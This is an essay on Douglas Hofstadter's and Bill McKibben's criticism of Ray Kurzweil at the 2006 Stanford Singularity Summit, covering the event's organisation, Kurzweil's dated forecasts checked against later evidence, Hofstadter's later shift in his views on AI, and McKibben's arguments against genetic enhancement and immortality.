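# Douglas Hofstadter and Bill McKibben as critics at the 2006 Singularity Summit

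## The 2006 summit and the forecasts in dispute

The Singularity Summit at Stanford was a free, one-day public conference on the prospect that machines will become far more intelligent than people. It took place on Saturday 13 May 2006 in the university's Memorial Auditorium. The keynote speaker was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of text and speech recognition systems, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out the previous autumn. Kurzweil expected computers to equal human intelligence by 2029 and to transform human life over the following two decades.

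Two other speakers criticized this view. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, doubted Kurzweil's timetable and his idea that human minds could move into computers. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, thought the promised future would not be worth having.

### Organisers, programme and audience

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, circulated the press release of 13 April that announced the event. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit in Palo Alto that studied how to make advanced AI beneficial. The host in the release is Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, a degree programme on the relations between people and computers. There were six co-sponsors:

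- the Singularity Institute
- KurzweilAI.net, Kurzweil's own website
- Clarium Capital Management, the hedge fund of the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel
- United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company
- MINE, a San Francisco design firm
- the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student group (transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human biological limits)

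Thiel and Tyler Emerson, the Singularity Institute's executive director, moderated. *The Singularity*, in the trade paper Computerwoche, lists a second Stanford host that is not in the release, the Center for the Study of Language and Information.

Accounts differ on whose event the summit was. *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, called the Singularity Institute "the principal driving force". Emerson replied that this was "partially accurate", but that the summit was a Stanford event, which the Symbolic Systems Program organised and the Institute co-sponsored. The Institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its history of the conference series, *Singularity Summit*, lists the founders as MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel.

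Evidence from people close to the event favours a division of labour.

 

Christine Peterson, one of the speakers, wrote before the summit in *Reserve now for Summit with Drexler, Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Thiel, Jurvetson, etc* that Emerson was "putting it together". After the summit, a blogger quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* credited Emerson with leading the effort "in conjunction with Kurzweil". An attendee, writing in Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?*, identified the blogger as Kurzweil's publicist, so she was well placed to know who led the effort but also had a professional reason to give Kurzweil credit.

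A year later the Institute ran the second summit under its own name and charged $50 a ticket. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) said "I have created the summit". Most likely, Stanford's programme was the formal host in 2006, while Emerson did much of the organising with Kurzweil's help. Thiel moderated, and his fund co-sponsored the event. Emerson told Fight Aging! that Thiel had joined partly because he was impressed by the Institute's aims, and by Yudkowsky's work in particular.

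The running order below follows a later index of recordings, *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, not the printed programme. The last column paraphrases the questions in the press release.

| Speaker | Talk | Question for the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff? | Will the change be gradual or rapid, and how will people keep control? |
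| Douglas Hofstadter | Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario | How likely are networks of "superminds" to eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades? |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Artificial Intelligence and existential risks | Would superintelligence reduce threats to human survival, such as nanotechnology in war? |
| Sebastian Thrun, director of Stanford's AI laboratory | Toward human-level intelligence in autonomous cars | How does AI compare with human skill after the recent race for driverless cars? |
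| Cory Doctorow, novelist | Singularity or Dark Age? | Will people control technology, or the reverse? |
| K. Eric Drexler, nanotechnology pioneer | Productive Nanosystems | Could tiny manufacturing systems build ever more complex ones, and so speed up change? |
| Max More, futurist | Cognitive and Emotional Singularities | Will emotional and ethical intelligence keep pace with reasoning power? |
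| Christine Peterson, nanotechnology advocate | Bringing Humanity and the Biosphere through the Singularity | How can people and the living world come through safely? |
| John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation | Searching for the Big Picture | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion | How can people steer runaway machine self-improvement to their benefit? |
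| Bill McKibben | Being good enough | None |
| Ray Kurzweil | Follow up | None |

Todd Davies of the Symbolic Systems Program opened the day with Emerson and Thiel. MIRI also lists recordings of two panel and question sessions. The organisers planned for McKibben to speak from Maine through Teleportec, a system that shows a remote speaker life-size and in three dimensions. Hofstadter was the only speaker asked how likely the whole scenario was, and nobody was asked whether people should want it.

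Kurzweil's publicist said more than 1,800 seats were filled and another 1,000 people were on the waiting list. Her first figure fits the size of the hall. *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), an April listing on an events site by the user michaelroyames, gave the seating as around 1,800. CNN Money's *Readying a radical business plan* (2006) independently reported a full house. The waiting-list figure comes only from the publicist, though a comment under the listing mentions a list of at least 200.

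### What "singularity" meant

The word "singularity" comes from physics, where nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised it as a term for the future of intelligence in his paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

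The summit's printed programme, which Science and Reason reproduced, describes the singularity as a predicted point in the growth of technology after which today's forecasts become unreliable. The cause would be superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The event's website gave enhanced human intelligence as another possible cause.

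In *Reinventing humanity*, an article for the magazine *The Futurist*, Kurzweil (2006) defined the singularity as a period of technological change so fast and far-reaching that it alters human existence irreversibly. He expected people to merge with their machines, so that the new intelligence would still count as human. A San Francisco Chronicle preview, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, instead emphasized an artificial intelligence that rapidly improves its own programming. Technology could change quickly and enhance people without any machine rewriting itself, so evidence for one version is not automatically evidence for the other.

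### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil forecast by exponential extrapolation, which assumes that a quantity will keep doubling at a regular interval. A familiar example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006) that January, he said that information technology doubled its power for a given price every year and would improve a billionfold in 25 years. Doubling every year would multiply it only about 34 million times in that period, since a billionfold gain takes 30 doublings. But Kurzweil also believed that the rate of growth was itself rising, and an average doubling time of ten months would produce a billionfold gain in 25 years.

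Kurzweil addressed the objection that exponential growth stops, using the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they have eaten the foliage. He answered that a particular technology may reach its limit without ending the wider trend. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, then moved to transistors, and the integrated circuit was by his count the fifth technology to continue the trend. A trend that has lasted through several changes of hardware is better evidence of continued growth than a trend in one device, but it does not guarantee that the next replacement will arrive on time.

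Kurzweil estimated that imitating a human brain would take 10<sup>16</sup> (ten thousand trillion) calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that level by 2010 and $1,000 worth of computing to reach it by 2020.

Kurzweil acknowledged that raw computing power does not supply the software, which he planned to get from the brain. He told ACM Ubiquity that the resolution of brain scans and the amount of data about the brain were both doubling every year. Researchers had already turned some of this data into working simulations of about two dozen regions, including the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons. He expected detailed models of every region by the mid-2020s and a full recreation of human intelligence by the end of that decade.

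Machines would then surpass humans. They would combine human skill at recognising patterns with faster thinking and more reliable memory, and could copy what they had learned to one another at electronic speed. Their capacity would keep doubling while that of biological brains stayed fixed.

Kurzweil thought that most people, including scientists, missed all this because they assumed that work would continue at its current pace. Dick Lepre, who attended the summit, recounted Kurzweil's favourite example in a Daily Kos diary. Halfway through the 15 years planned for the Human Genome Project, researchers had finished 1% of the work, and they completed the other 99% in the next five years. Lepre warned that the numbers might be slightly off, but if 1% of a job is done and the completed share doubles each year, the job will be finished within seven years.

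The analogy is weaker for the brain than for the genome. A genome has a known length, so anyone can calculate what fraction remains to be sequenced. Nobody had a comparable measure of how much of the brain's working was understood, and doubling the scan data does not double understanding. The 2029 date depends most heavily on this step from data to understanding, which has the least direct measurement to support it.

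Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to progress as a whole. CNN Money reported that he told the summit the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. In *Reinventing humanity* he derived this from a rate of innovation that doubles every decade. After ten doublings, the rate at the end of the century is 1,024 times as high. Adding up the progress over the century gives nearly 15,000 years, the same order of magnitude as his figure. The premise is harder to check than the arithmetic because "a year of progress" has no agreed unit.

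### The forecasts as he gave them in 2006

Four predictions with dates matter most for what followed. Bloggers recorded the first two at the summit, and Fight Aging! collected their reports. The other two come from Kurzweil's statement in the press release.

- By 2020, a $1,000 personal computer would have the power of a human brain.
- Within 15 years, or by about 2021, life expectancy would rise by a year every year.
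- By 2029, computers would pass the Turing test, which a computer passes if a judge conversing by text cannot tell it from a person.
- By the 2040s, civilisation would be billions of times more intelligent.

The first two dates have now passed. The life-expectancy forecast was the most personal of the four, because someone who gains a year of life expectancy for every year lived never gets closer to their expected death. It was again based on a doubling curve. Kurzweil (2006), in *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion*, treated biology as a branch of information technology and pointed out that the amount of genetic data researchers could sequence had doubled every year.

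He attached large promises to these dates. In his summit talk he said that ageing and illness would be reversed, that hunger and poverty would be solved, and that nanotechnology (molecular-scale engineering) would make even death "a soluble problem". CNN Money also reported that he expected uploading, or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer that would run it, shortly after the 2020s.

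### Possibility, date and desirability

Davies said in the press release that some people welcomed the singularity while others thought it unlikely, dangerous or undesirable. Calling it unlikely is a different objection from calling it undesirable, and Kurzweil needed a different answer for each.

Whether such a future is possible depends on what minds and machines are. Kurzweil's argument on this point did not rely on growth curves. He told ACM Ubiquity that even the philosopher John Searle, one of his critics, accepted that a neuron is a complicated machine, and that a hundred billion neurons must then be a machine too. If so, an artificial system could in principle do what a brain does, but the argument does not settle whether an uploaded copy would be the same person as the original.

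The doubling curves bear directly on when human-level machines might arrive, which is a separate question from whether they are possible. A reader can accept that they are possible and still think Kurzweil's date of 2029 is wrong by a century. Slower growth in computing, or slower progress in understanding the brain, would delay the future he predicts without ruling it out.

Neither answer shows whether that future is desirable. Kurzweil expected beneficial uses of the new technologies to outweigh harmful ones, though he conceded in *Reinventing humanity* that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled". He favoured giving up a few especially dangerous capabilities but thought wider limits unethical while disease and poverty remained. An opponent could accept all of Kurzweil's dates and still reject that judgement, and early dates would make the opposition more urgent.

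Hofstadter, who had convened a Stanford symposium on similar forecasts in 2000, addressed whether and when the singularity could happen. Steve Jurvetson's *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006) records that he used his own cartoons to argue against the prediction of uploading. McKibben addressed whether the singularity was desirable. Three days before the summit, Bill Hibbard wrote in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that McKibben wanted a total prohibition of the radical new technologies.

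## Hofstadter's doubts about the dates and about uploading

### The 2000 symposium

Hofstadter had been arguing about Kurzweil's forecasts for six years before the summit. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Robot*, both published in 1999, predicted that computers would overtake people intellectually in the coming century. Hofstadter responded by organising a free public symposium at Stanford on 1 April 2000, titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Engelbart (2000) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. According to the announcement, the two books "are not the works of crackpots", though their scenarios were surrealistic and often shocking.

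Kurzweil and Moravec spoke, as did Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms (programs that evolve solutions by variation and selection). The panelists were the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, the radio astronomer Frank Drake and John Koza, the inventor of genetic programming. Hofstadter moderated.

Hofstadter admitted to the audience that he had stacked the panel by inviting nobody who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain, so the speakers could skip the dispute over whether machines can think. An attendee's report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, gives the question he wanted to discuss as "Who will be 'we' in '93?", where '93 could stand for 2093 or 2493. He was asking whether our successors will still count as "us" if people build or become something very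 different.

Much of the afternoon's discussion was about the dates instead. Holland, the main sceptic about them, compared AI with fusion power. He said fusion research had cost billions of dollars over five decades without getting very far because the theory was not good enough, and that the theory of intelligence was even weaker. He also asked Kurzweil why software should improve at anything like the pace of Moore's law, and Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. Kelly answered the title question with a flat no. He expected machine intelligences to fill many specialised niches, as the calculator had, without any one of them replacing people altogether.

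Holland's comparison assumes that a good theory has to come before a working machine. That is a reasonable assumption about a reactor, but AI researchers later built systems that could hold a conversation before anyone could explain in detail how they did it.

When the symposium ended, Hofstadter told the Ceptual Institute's reporter that he had heard nothing new that day to bring him closer to the theory of life and mind he was looking for. He set out his reservations in the essay "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", published in *Perspectives on Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2005), a collection in Holland's honour.

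### The talk in 2006

Hofstadter spoke directly after Kurzweil at the summit. The Singularity Institute had put recordings of the day online by May 2007 (Boing Boing, 2007). This account of his talk relies on reports from people who heard it, in the hall or on the recording, and on one passage that the Institute quoted.

The broadest summary of Hofstadter's doubts is Psybertron Asks' *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, a blog post about a recording of his talk. The blogger noted Hofstadter's scepticism about short timescales, immortality and "hockey-sticks", meaning curves that run flat and then rise sharply. The blogger wasn't sure whether the recording dated from 2007 or 2009, but it must be the 2006 talk, because *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* lists Hofstadter only for that year.

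In *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter*, a Hacker News discussion started by the user msg (2008), a member of the summit audience recalled the mathematics behind that last complaint. As they remembered it, Hofstadter pointed out that an exponential curve has no "knee", no special point where slow growth turns into fast growth. Another commenter thought this unfair, since one could put the knee where the slope reaches 1.

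Hofstadter was right about the curve. If computing power doubles every year, it grows by the same proportion throughout, and the apparent bend depends on how someone draws the graph. The slope-of-1 rule fails for the same reason, since measuring the power in units a thousand times smaller makes the slope reach 1 about ten years earlier. A third commenter suggested choosing units that are meaningful to you. Kurzweil could do that by using the power of one human brain as his unit, and the year in which a computer reaches 1 would then matter a good deal. But it would matter because of the estimate of the brain's power and the assumption that equal power brings equal intelligence, not because of the curve's shape.

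The listeners' notes contain little about the assumption that faster hardware would lead to minds. Hofstadter explained his thinking about it to Kim in a 2023 podcast episode, *Doug Hofstadter*. He had learned to program around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program, and he came to see AI as the art of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid. He thought it would take hundreds of years to get anywhere near a human mind. On this view Moore's law was irrelevant, because running a rigid program on a faster machine doesn't make it less rigid.

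*Short Attention Span Theater* doesn't describe the cartoons that Hofstadter used against uploading, but the Ceptual Institute's report records two that he showed in 2000. In one, a fish scoffs at the idea of life out of water while a frog hops ashore going "ribbit, ribbit". In the other, a scientist scoffs at the idea of thought in silicon while an automaton of the year 2150 goes by, repeating "robot, robot". The title of the Psybertron post plays on the same words, so he probably showed the pair again in 2006. If he did, they conflict with the usual picture of him as the man who said it couldn't be done, since both make the doubter look foolish.

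For uploading to let someone escape death, a mind must be a pattern that different hardware could run, someone must be able to read that pattern out of a brain in enough detail, and the copy must be the same person as the original. Hofstadter accepted the first condition. He told Kim that human creativity comes from the brain's hardware and nothing else, and he had long argued against philosophers such as John Searle who denied that a computer could do the same. His objection to uploading must therefore have been to the other conditions or to the dates, but the listeners did not write down which.

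Hofstadter's recorded objection to the promise of immortality concerns Kurzweil's motives. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) quotes a 2008 interview in which he said that Kurzweil was terrified of his own mortality and that this "badly distorts his vision". This is a weak argument against uploading, because wanting something to be true doesn't make it false. One Hacker News commenter also replied that being afraid of death seems perfectly rational. The objection is a stronger argument against Kurzweil's dates. Kurzweil was born in 1948, and he predicted that life expectancy would start to rise by a year every year when he was about 73, just in time for him to benefit.

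Hofstadter also worried that the wilder claims discredited the whole subject, according to Psybertron Asks. He put this more rudely in a 2007 interview with the magazine *American Scientist*, saying that reading Kurzweil and Moravec was like being served good food and dog excrement blended together, so that nobody could tell which was which. He added that the ideas were harder to disentangle because both men were smart.

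Despite his scepticism, Hofstadter complained that mainstream scientists were neither taking the core idea seriously nor producing serious arguments against it. The Institute quoted him on this in a press release for its second summit. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology and the wildcard of advanced software* (2007) reproduces the release. He said that the singularity idea, "even if it seems wild", raised vital questions about humanity, and that it would be "hugely irresponsible" for scientists not to try to work out what was coming. In the same passage he described the cloud of questions as "rapidly approaching", which suggests he did not think the problem was safely centuries off. The Institute had an obvious interest in picking a friendly passage from a critical talk, but two independent listeners, at Psybertron Asks and Science and Reason, also reported his call for more serious discussion,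 so the quotation seems representative.

Hofstadter never called superhuman AI impossible. In the 2008 interview quoted in Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI*, he was asked whether machines would one day reach human intelligence and answered, "I suppose it will eventually, yes", but he didn't want to be around for it. He said he would have been extremely upset if the field had already come close, because that would have made him fear that human minds "were not deep". He considered Kurzweil the pessimist, because he thought only someone with a low opinion of the mind could expect engineers to match it within a few decades.

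### Kurzweil's dates against the record

Twenty years later, some of the dates that Hofstadter doubted can be checked. Supercomputers reached 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, almost on time. He had predicted 2010, and Japan's K computer passed that speed in November 2011, using 64-bit numbers, the usual format for scientific work.

His prediction that the same speed would cost $1,000 by 2020 was badly wrong. Graphics cards are the cheapest source of raw computing power a consumer can buy. By Nvidia's specifications, its GeForce RTX 3080, which went on sale in September 2020 at $699, performs about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Scaled up to $1,000, that is less than a two-hundredth of Kurzweil's figure. The RTX 5080, launched at $999 in January 2025 and still on sale in 2026, performs about 5.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> in the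 same format, which is short of his figure by a factor of nearly 180. At launch prices, speed per dollar improved by about a third in a little over four years, whereas doubling every year would have improved it about twentyfold.

A chip's speed depends heavily on the format of the numbers it processes. Many AI programs work acceptably with very coarse numbers, and Nvidia advertises 1.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for the RTX 5080 in 4-bit arithmetic, with a shortcut that skips zeros. Even on this most generous count, a thousand dollars bought less than a fifth of a brain's computing power five years after the predicted date. Kurzweil never specified how precise his "calculations" had to be, so the target is somewhat vague.

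His life-expectancy forecast for about 2021 also failed. According to the National Center for Health Statistics, US life expectancy at birth rose by roughly one year over thirteen years, from just under 78 in 2006 to 78.8 in 2019. It then fell to 76.4 in 2021 because of the pandemic. It did climb by a year every year from 2021 to 2023, but this was a recovery from covid deaths, and at 78.4 it was still slightly below its 2019 level.

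Kurzweil's prediction that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029 fared much better. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then decide which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular character. Guessing would have given 50%, so the judges found the machine more convincing than the real people. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing the same character, scored 56%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, which suggests the judges weren't just guessing.

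In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass a version of the Turing test by 2029 that is much harder than five minutes of small talk. Under their rules, three judges each question the machine and three human rivals, spending two hours with each. The machine has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human, and also has to rank well against the rivals.

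By late 2026 AI could do far more than converse. Models were finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Todd had been more bullish than most, predicting that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Still, OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed without help only 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours.

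It is too early to judge Kurzweil's prediction of full human-level intelligence by 2029, but it now looks much closer to the truth than Hofstadter's hundreds of years. Kurzweil was less accurate about how it would happen. He expected the software to come from region-by-region brain scans and the hardware to sit on a desk. Today's systems are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text and other data, and the strongest run in data centres. Hofstadter had good grounds for doubting the route from cheap chips and brain scans to minds, but he was wrong to conclude that if this route was slow, there was no faster one.

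### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter's confidence had weakened well before 2006. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had guessed that only a generally intelligent program would beat every human at chess, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. A music program called EMI bothered him more. He had a pianist play two mazurkas to an audience at the Eastman School of Music, one by Chopin and one by EMI, and many of the faculty mistook EMI's piece for Chopin's.

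The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell heard Hofstadter describe all this to a group of Google engineers in 2014 and recorded it in her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. He told the engineers he was terrified. Afterwards he explained to Mitchell that he was still very sceptical of Kurzweil's scenarios, but had begun to think that they might be right and that everyone would be caught off guard.

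By 2023 Hofstadter had lost most of his scepticism. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023) dates his podcast with Kim to 29 June of that year. He told her that his most basic beliefs about the subject were collapsing. Go programs had followed chess programs, and then came machine translation, good answers to hard questions and even poetry. He expected machines to become far more intelligent than people "very soon", but wavered between five years, twenty years and having no idea. He thought about it practically every day, and it depressed him.

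One of his reasons comes from his own theory of meaning. In the 1960s he had written a program that produced grammatical sentences from randomly chosen words, and he had asked himself why his own sentences meant something and the program's did not. He concluded that symbols have meaning when they reliably track things in the world. ChatGPT still made glaring mistakes, and he had seen it "prove" that every number of the form 3n+1 is odd, which fails at n = 1. But most of its output was coherent, so by his own standard he had to grant it some meaning, and with meaning came ideas, then thinking, then some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the current systems were. The step to meaning is the most secure, because anyone can check whether words match facts, while the step to consciousness is much less secure, because a system could track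 the world very well without experiencing anything.

Another reason went against the theory he had argued for decades, that a self arises from a "strange loop", a system that turns back and represents itself, as Gödel's sentence about arithmetic refers to itself. Language models surprised Hofstadter because signals pass through their networks in only one direction, and he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of that. He may have conceded too much, because a language model produces one word, or part of a word, at a time and takes its own output back in as input before producing the next. This is a loop, though it runs through the text instead of the network. It is an open question whether it is the kind of loop his theory requires.

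Hofstadter was still worried two years later. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, Horgan (2025) asked him whether he took the idea of an approaching singularity seriously. Hofstadter answered that it was "very possible", that he couldn't give a time frame and that he was very frightened. He compared humanity to a driver who enters a bank of fog and speeds up.

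He also told Horgan how the question he put to the symposium in 2000 had changed. In about 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?" A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and now he wondered whether it should be 2033. He made no forecast, but the year in his question had gone from five centuries away to eight years away.

Hofstadter has given up his 2006 doubts about the short timescales, along with the belief behind them that the mind was too deep for engineers to match any time soon. He told Kim that perhaps the mind was not so mysterious, and that this made him feel diminished, much as he had predicted in 2008. His demand that people take the question seriously has become more urgent. He has not withdrawn his objections to uploading or immortality, and he included neither among the things he told Kim and Horgan he now expects. Kurzweil thought people would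 merge with their machines and carry on, whereas Hofstadter told Horgan that humanity might end up "like cockroaches or amoebas" beside the successors it had built.

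## McKibben's argument that human life is already good enough

### The talk

McKibben was due to give his talk, "Being good enough", from Maine through the Teleportec system. *Kurzweil teleports to nanotech conference* (KurzweilAI, 2002) reports that Kurzweil had already used the system to address a conference in Texas from an office in New York. A blog post, *The (holographic) singularity is near* (2008), describes it as a "souped-up video feed" that also lets the speaker see the audience. McKibben certainly gave the talk, because a blogger covered it live and MIRI lists a recording, but it is less certain whether the audience saw a life-size figure or an ordinary video picture.

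According to a post on the Responsible Nanotechnology site, quoted by Fight Aging!, McKibben objected mainly to people who seek immortality, and said that we should aim to live instead of aiming to live forever. He also said that people were less happy than they had been 50 years earlier, and that enthusiasts for technology always answered that "more is better". The blogger was unsympathetic and considered this a strawman, but McKibben made all three points in his own writing of those years, so the summary is probably fair.

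A fuller text on the same theme has a less certain origin. Synthetic Zero's *@billmckibben vs the Cult of the Singularity* reproduces what looks like the end of a speech and links it to the environmental journal Dark Mountain's *Issue 8* (2015), which came out that autumn. In the passage, McKibben mocks the geneticist Lee Silver's prediction that our engineered descendants will spend their endless lives on questions such as why there is something rather than nothing. McKibben prefers questions like "do you think you could ever love me too".

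The speech would have suited the summit well, but nothing connects it to Stanford, and McKibben could have given it on many other occasions. He had used the same Silver passage in a 2003 book, and that September he gave a public lecture in Vancouver under the book's title, which survives as a recording, *Enough* (2003). It is therefore safer to treat the speech as a separate statement, published in 2015.

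### The argument of *Enough*

The book was *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age*. Its main target is germline engineering, which means changing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. McKibben applied the same reasoning to robotics, nanotechnology and AI, and the book's second chapter discusses what Kurzweil and Moravec promised. His case rests on five premises:

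1. A child whose parents chose its traits cannot know which achievements are its own.
2. Competition between parents will turn a free choice into a compulsory one.
3. A meaningful life depends on limits, including death.
4. Life in rich societies is already good enough.
5. Societies can refuse a technology.

McKibben accepted some forms of genetic medicine but opposed human enhancement, the use of technology to raise abilities or lifespan beyond the normal range. In *Design-a-kid* (2003), an essay for the Christian Century, he welcomed somatic gene therapy, which alters a patient's own body cells without affecting their descendants. He also accepted embryo screening for couples who carry serious genetic diseases.

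### The engineered runner

In *Enough*, McKibben imagines a sixteen-year-old girl who finds herself "unaccountably happy". She may be falling in love, or an artificial chromosome her parents bought may be raising her serotonin. If they also bought her extra intelligence, she can't be sure her doubts are her own.

McKibben, a keen runner, opens his Guardian article *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy* (2003) with a marathon he ran in Ottawa at 41. He was aiming for three hours and twenty minutes, which would qualify him for the Boston marathon. By about mile 23 he was still on pace, running each mile in seven and a half minutes, but he realised that training alone would not get him to the finish and that the race was becoming a test of will.

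If McKibben's parents had bought him genes for blood that carries more oxygen, he would have finished the marathon sooner, and his time would have been a weaker measure of his own effort. But he could also have set himself a harder target, and at mile 23 he would have been just as tired and just as free to slow down. Ronald Bailey made the same point in Reason's *Enough Already* about a gene-enhanced rock climber, who would still find climbs that tested her to the limit. McKibben's worry applies only if his parents had also bought him genes for determination. Then, when he refused to slow down, he might wonder whether he was only doing what they had paid for.

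An unengineered runner could have a similar worry, since nobody chooses how stubborn to be. In a review of *Enough* for the Journal of Medical Ethics, Chessa (2004) imagined Sally, a virtuoso pianist whose parents bought no genetic enhancements. Sally could still suspect that her genes deserve the credit for her playing, yet people in her position don't seem to suffer much from the thought. If engineered children would suffer more, it must be because somebody chose their genes, and Chessa thought McKibben never properly explained why that should matter.

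*Design-a-kid* offers the beginnings of an explanation. McKibben granted that parents already try to mould their children, but said that much of growing up consists of rebelling against the mould, and "it's hard to rebel against the proteins". He compared germline engineering to drugging a child from birth, and added that part of the blessing of Prozac is that you can stop taking it. This is a good objection to engineering a child to be devout, a possibility that Gregory Stock of UCLA had raised, but a poor one to giving a child a better immune system, because a healthy child can still believe or become anything.

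Bailey's main charge was that McKibben had it "exactly backward" when he called these "the most anti-choice technologies anyone's ever thought of", because strength, health and intelligence give people more options. He also pointed out that no child consents to the genes it gets by chance. Bailey was right about traits useful for almost any purpose, but his reply is much less convincing for traits that steer a child towards its parents' purposes, such as piety or a love of the piano.

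In passages quoted in Joho the Blog's *Steve Talbott on Taking the You out of Eugenics*, Talbott, himself a critic of technology, argued that McKibben credited DNA with far too much power over who we are. Talbott thought this premise helped the genetic engineers, because people who think they are their DNA are the ones who will want to upgrade it.

Later genetic research mostly supports Talbott. McKibben wrote of a daughter "specced for good grades". In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues published a study of about three million people that found nearly 4,000 genetic variants associated with years of schooling. A score that combined information from across the genome explained only 12–16% of the differences in schooling between people, so parents could not use these variants to guarantee a child good grades. Talbott nevertheless agreed with McKibben that enthusiasts were attacking something important.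 He drew the line between conversation, in which parent and child both have a say, and one-sided manipulation. This distinction supports McKibben's first premise better than the power of genes does, because it would hold even if the engineering worked badly.

### Competition between parents

McKibben expected that parents would soon lose the freedom to refuse to engineer their children. George Gessert, reviewing the book for Leonardo, summarised the prediction as an "arms race" in which parents must either engineer their children or practise something like child abuse. Each new baby would also be an improvement on the last. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Please, sir, could I have less?'* asked whether parents would come to see their older children as obsolete versions, still loved but less capable than their younger siblings.

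The mechanism is easiest to see when the number of prizes is fixed, as when two families' children compete for one university place. If neither family engineers its child, the chances are even. If only one does, its child gets ahead. If both do, the chances are even again, but both families have paid for the procedure and accepted its risks. Whatever one family does, the other does better by engineering its child, though both would prefer that neither did. This doesn't apply to resistance to malaria, which is worth having however many other children have it.

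Bailey answered that people can opt out, as the Amish do with cars, and that cheap enhancement would reduce inequality by offering everyone what some children now get by luck. Opting out works well for the Amish because they have their own communities, but a family whose children will compete with engineered classmates has no such protection. In a sympathetic review of *Enough*, the economist Richard Norgaard argued more broadly that if some people acquired traits far superior to ours, what it means to be human would be lost even for those left behind. He called the book as prophetic as *The End of Nature*, McKibben's early warning about climate change. The comparison is generous, but Norgaard had identified the weakness in leaving everything to private choice, which is that other people's choices affect the value of your own.

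The more the engineering can do, the stronger the race would be, so McKibben can't fully accept Talbott's correction without weakening his own prediction. But parents might compete even over a small or imaginary advantage, as they do with expensive tutoring.

### Death and meaning

At the summit McKibben concentrated on immortality. He had already made his case against it in *Passing On*, an essay in Creative Nonfiction adapted from *Enough*. He found the usual arguments for living forever trivial. When enthusiasts said we would have time to get really good at the piano, he replied that Mozart did his work before he was 35. He argued that without death no time would be right for anything, because every moment would be like every other. People would also, he thought, lose the chance to sacrifice themselves, and he had in mind less martyrs than parents who raise a child knowing the child will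 replace them.

In Fight Aging!'s *Healthy Life Extension Versus Living Forever*, advocates of longer life replied that by this logic we should execute everyone at 30. That is unfair to McKibben, who thought meaning might survive a gradual lengthening of life up to a limit of about 120 years. They also pointed out, much more convincingly, that hardly any transhumanists expected to live forever and that the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey was talking about a few extra centuries.

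Stopping ageing would not stop accidents or murders. Someone who never aged but kept a one in a thousand chance of dying each year, roughly the risk for an American in their twenties, would live for about a thousand years on average. That life would still end, and it would still have room for sacrifice. McKibben needs to explain why life would lose its meaning at 120 and not at 80 or 1,000, but in the essay he claims only that human harmonies depend on "the approximate shape of a human life".

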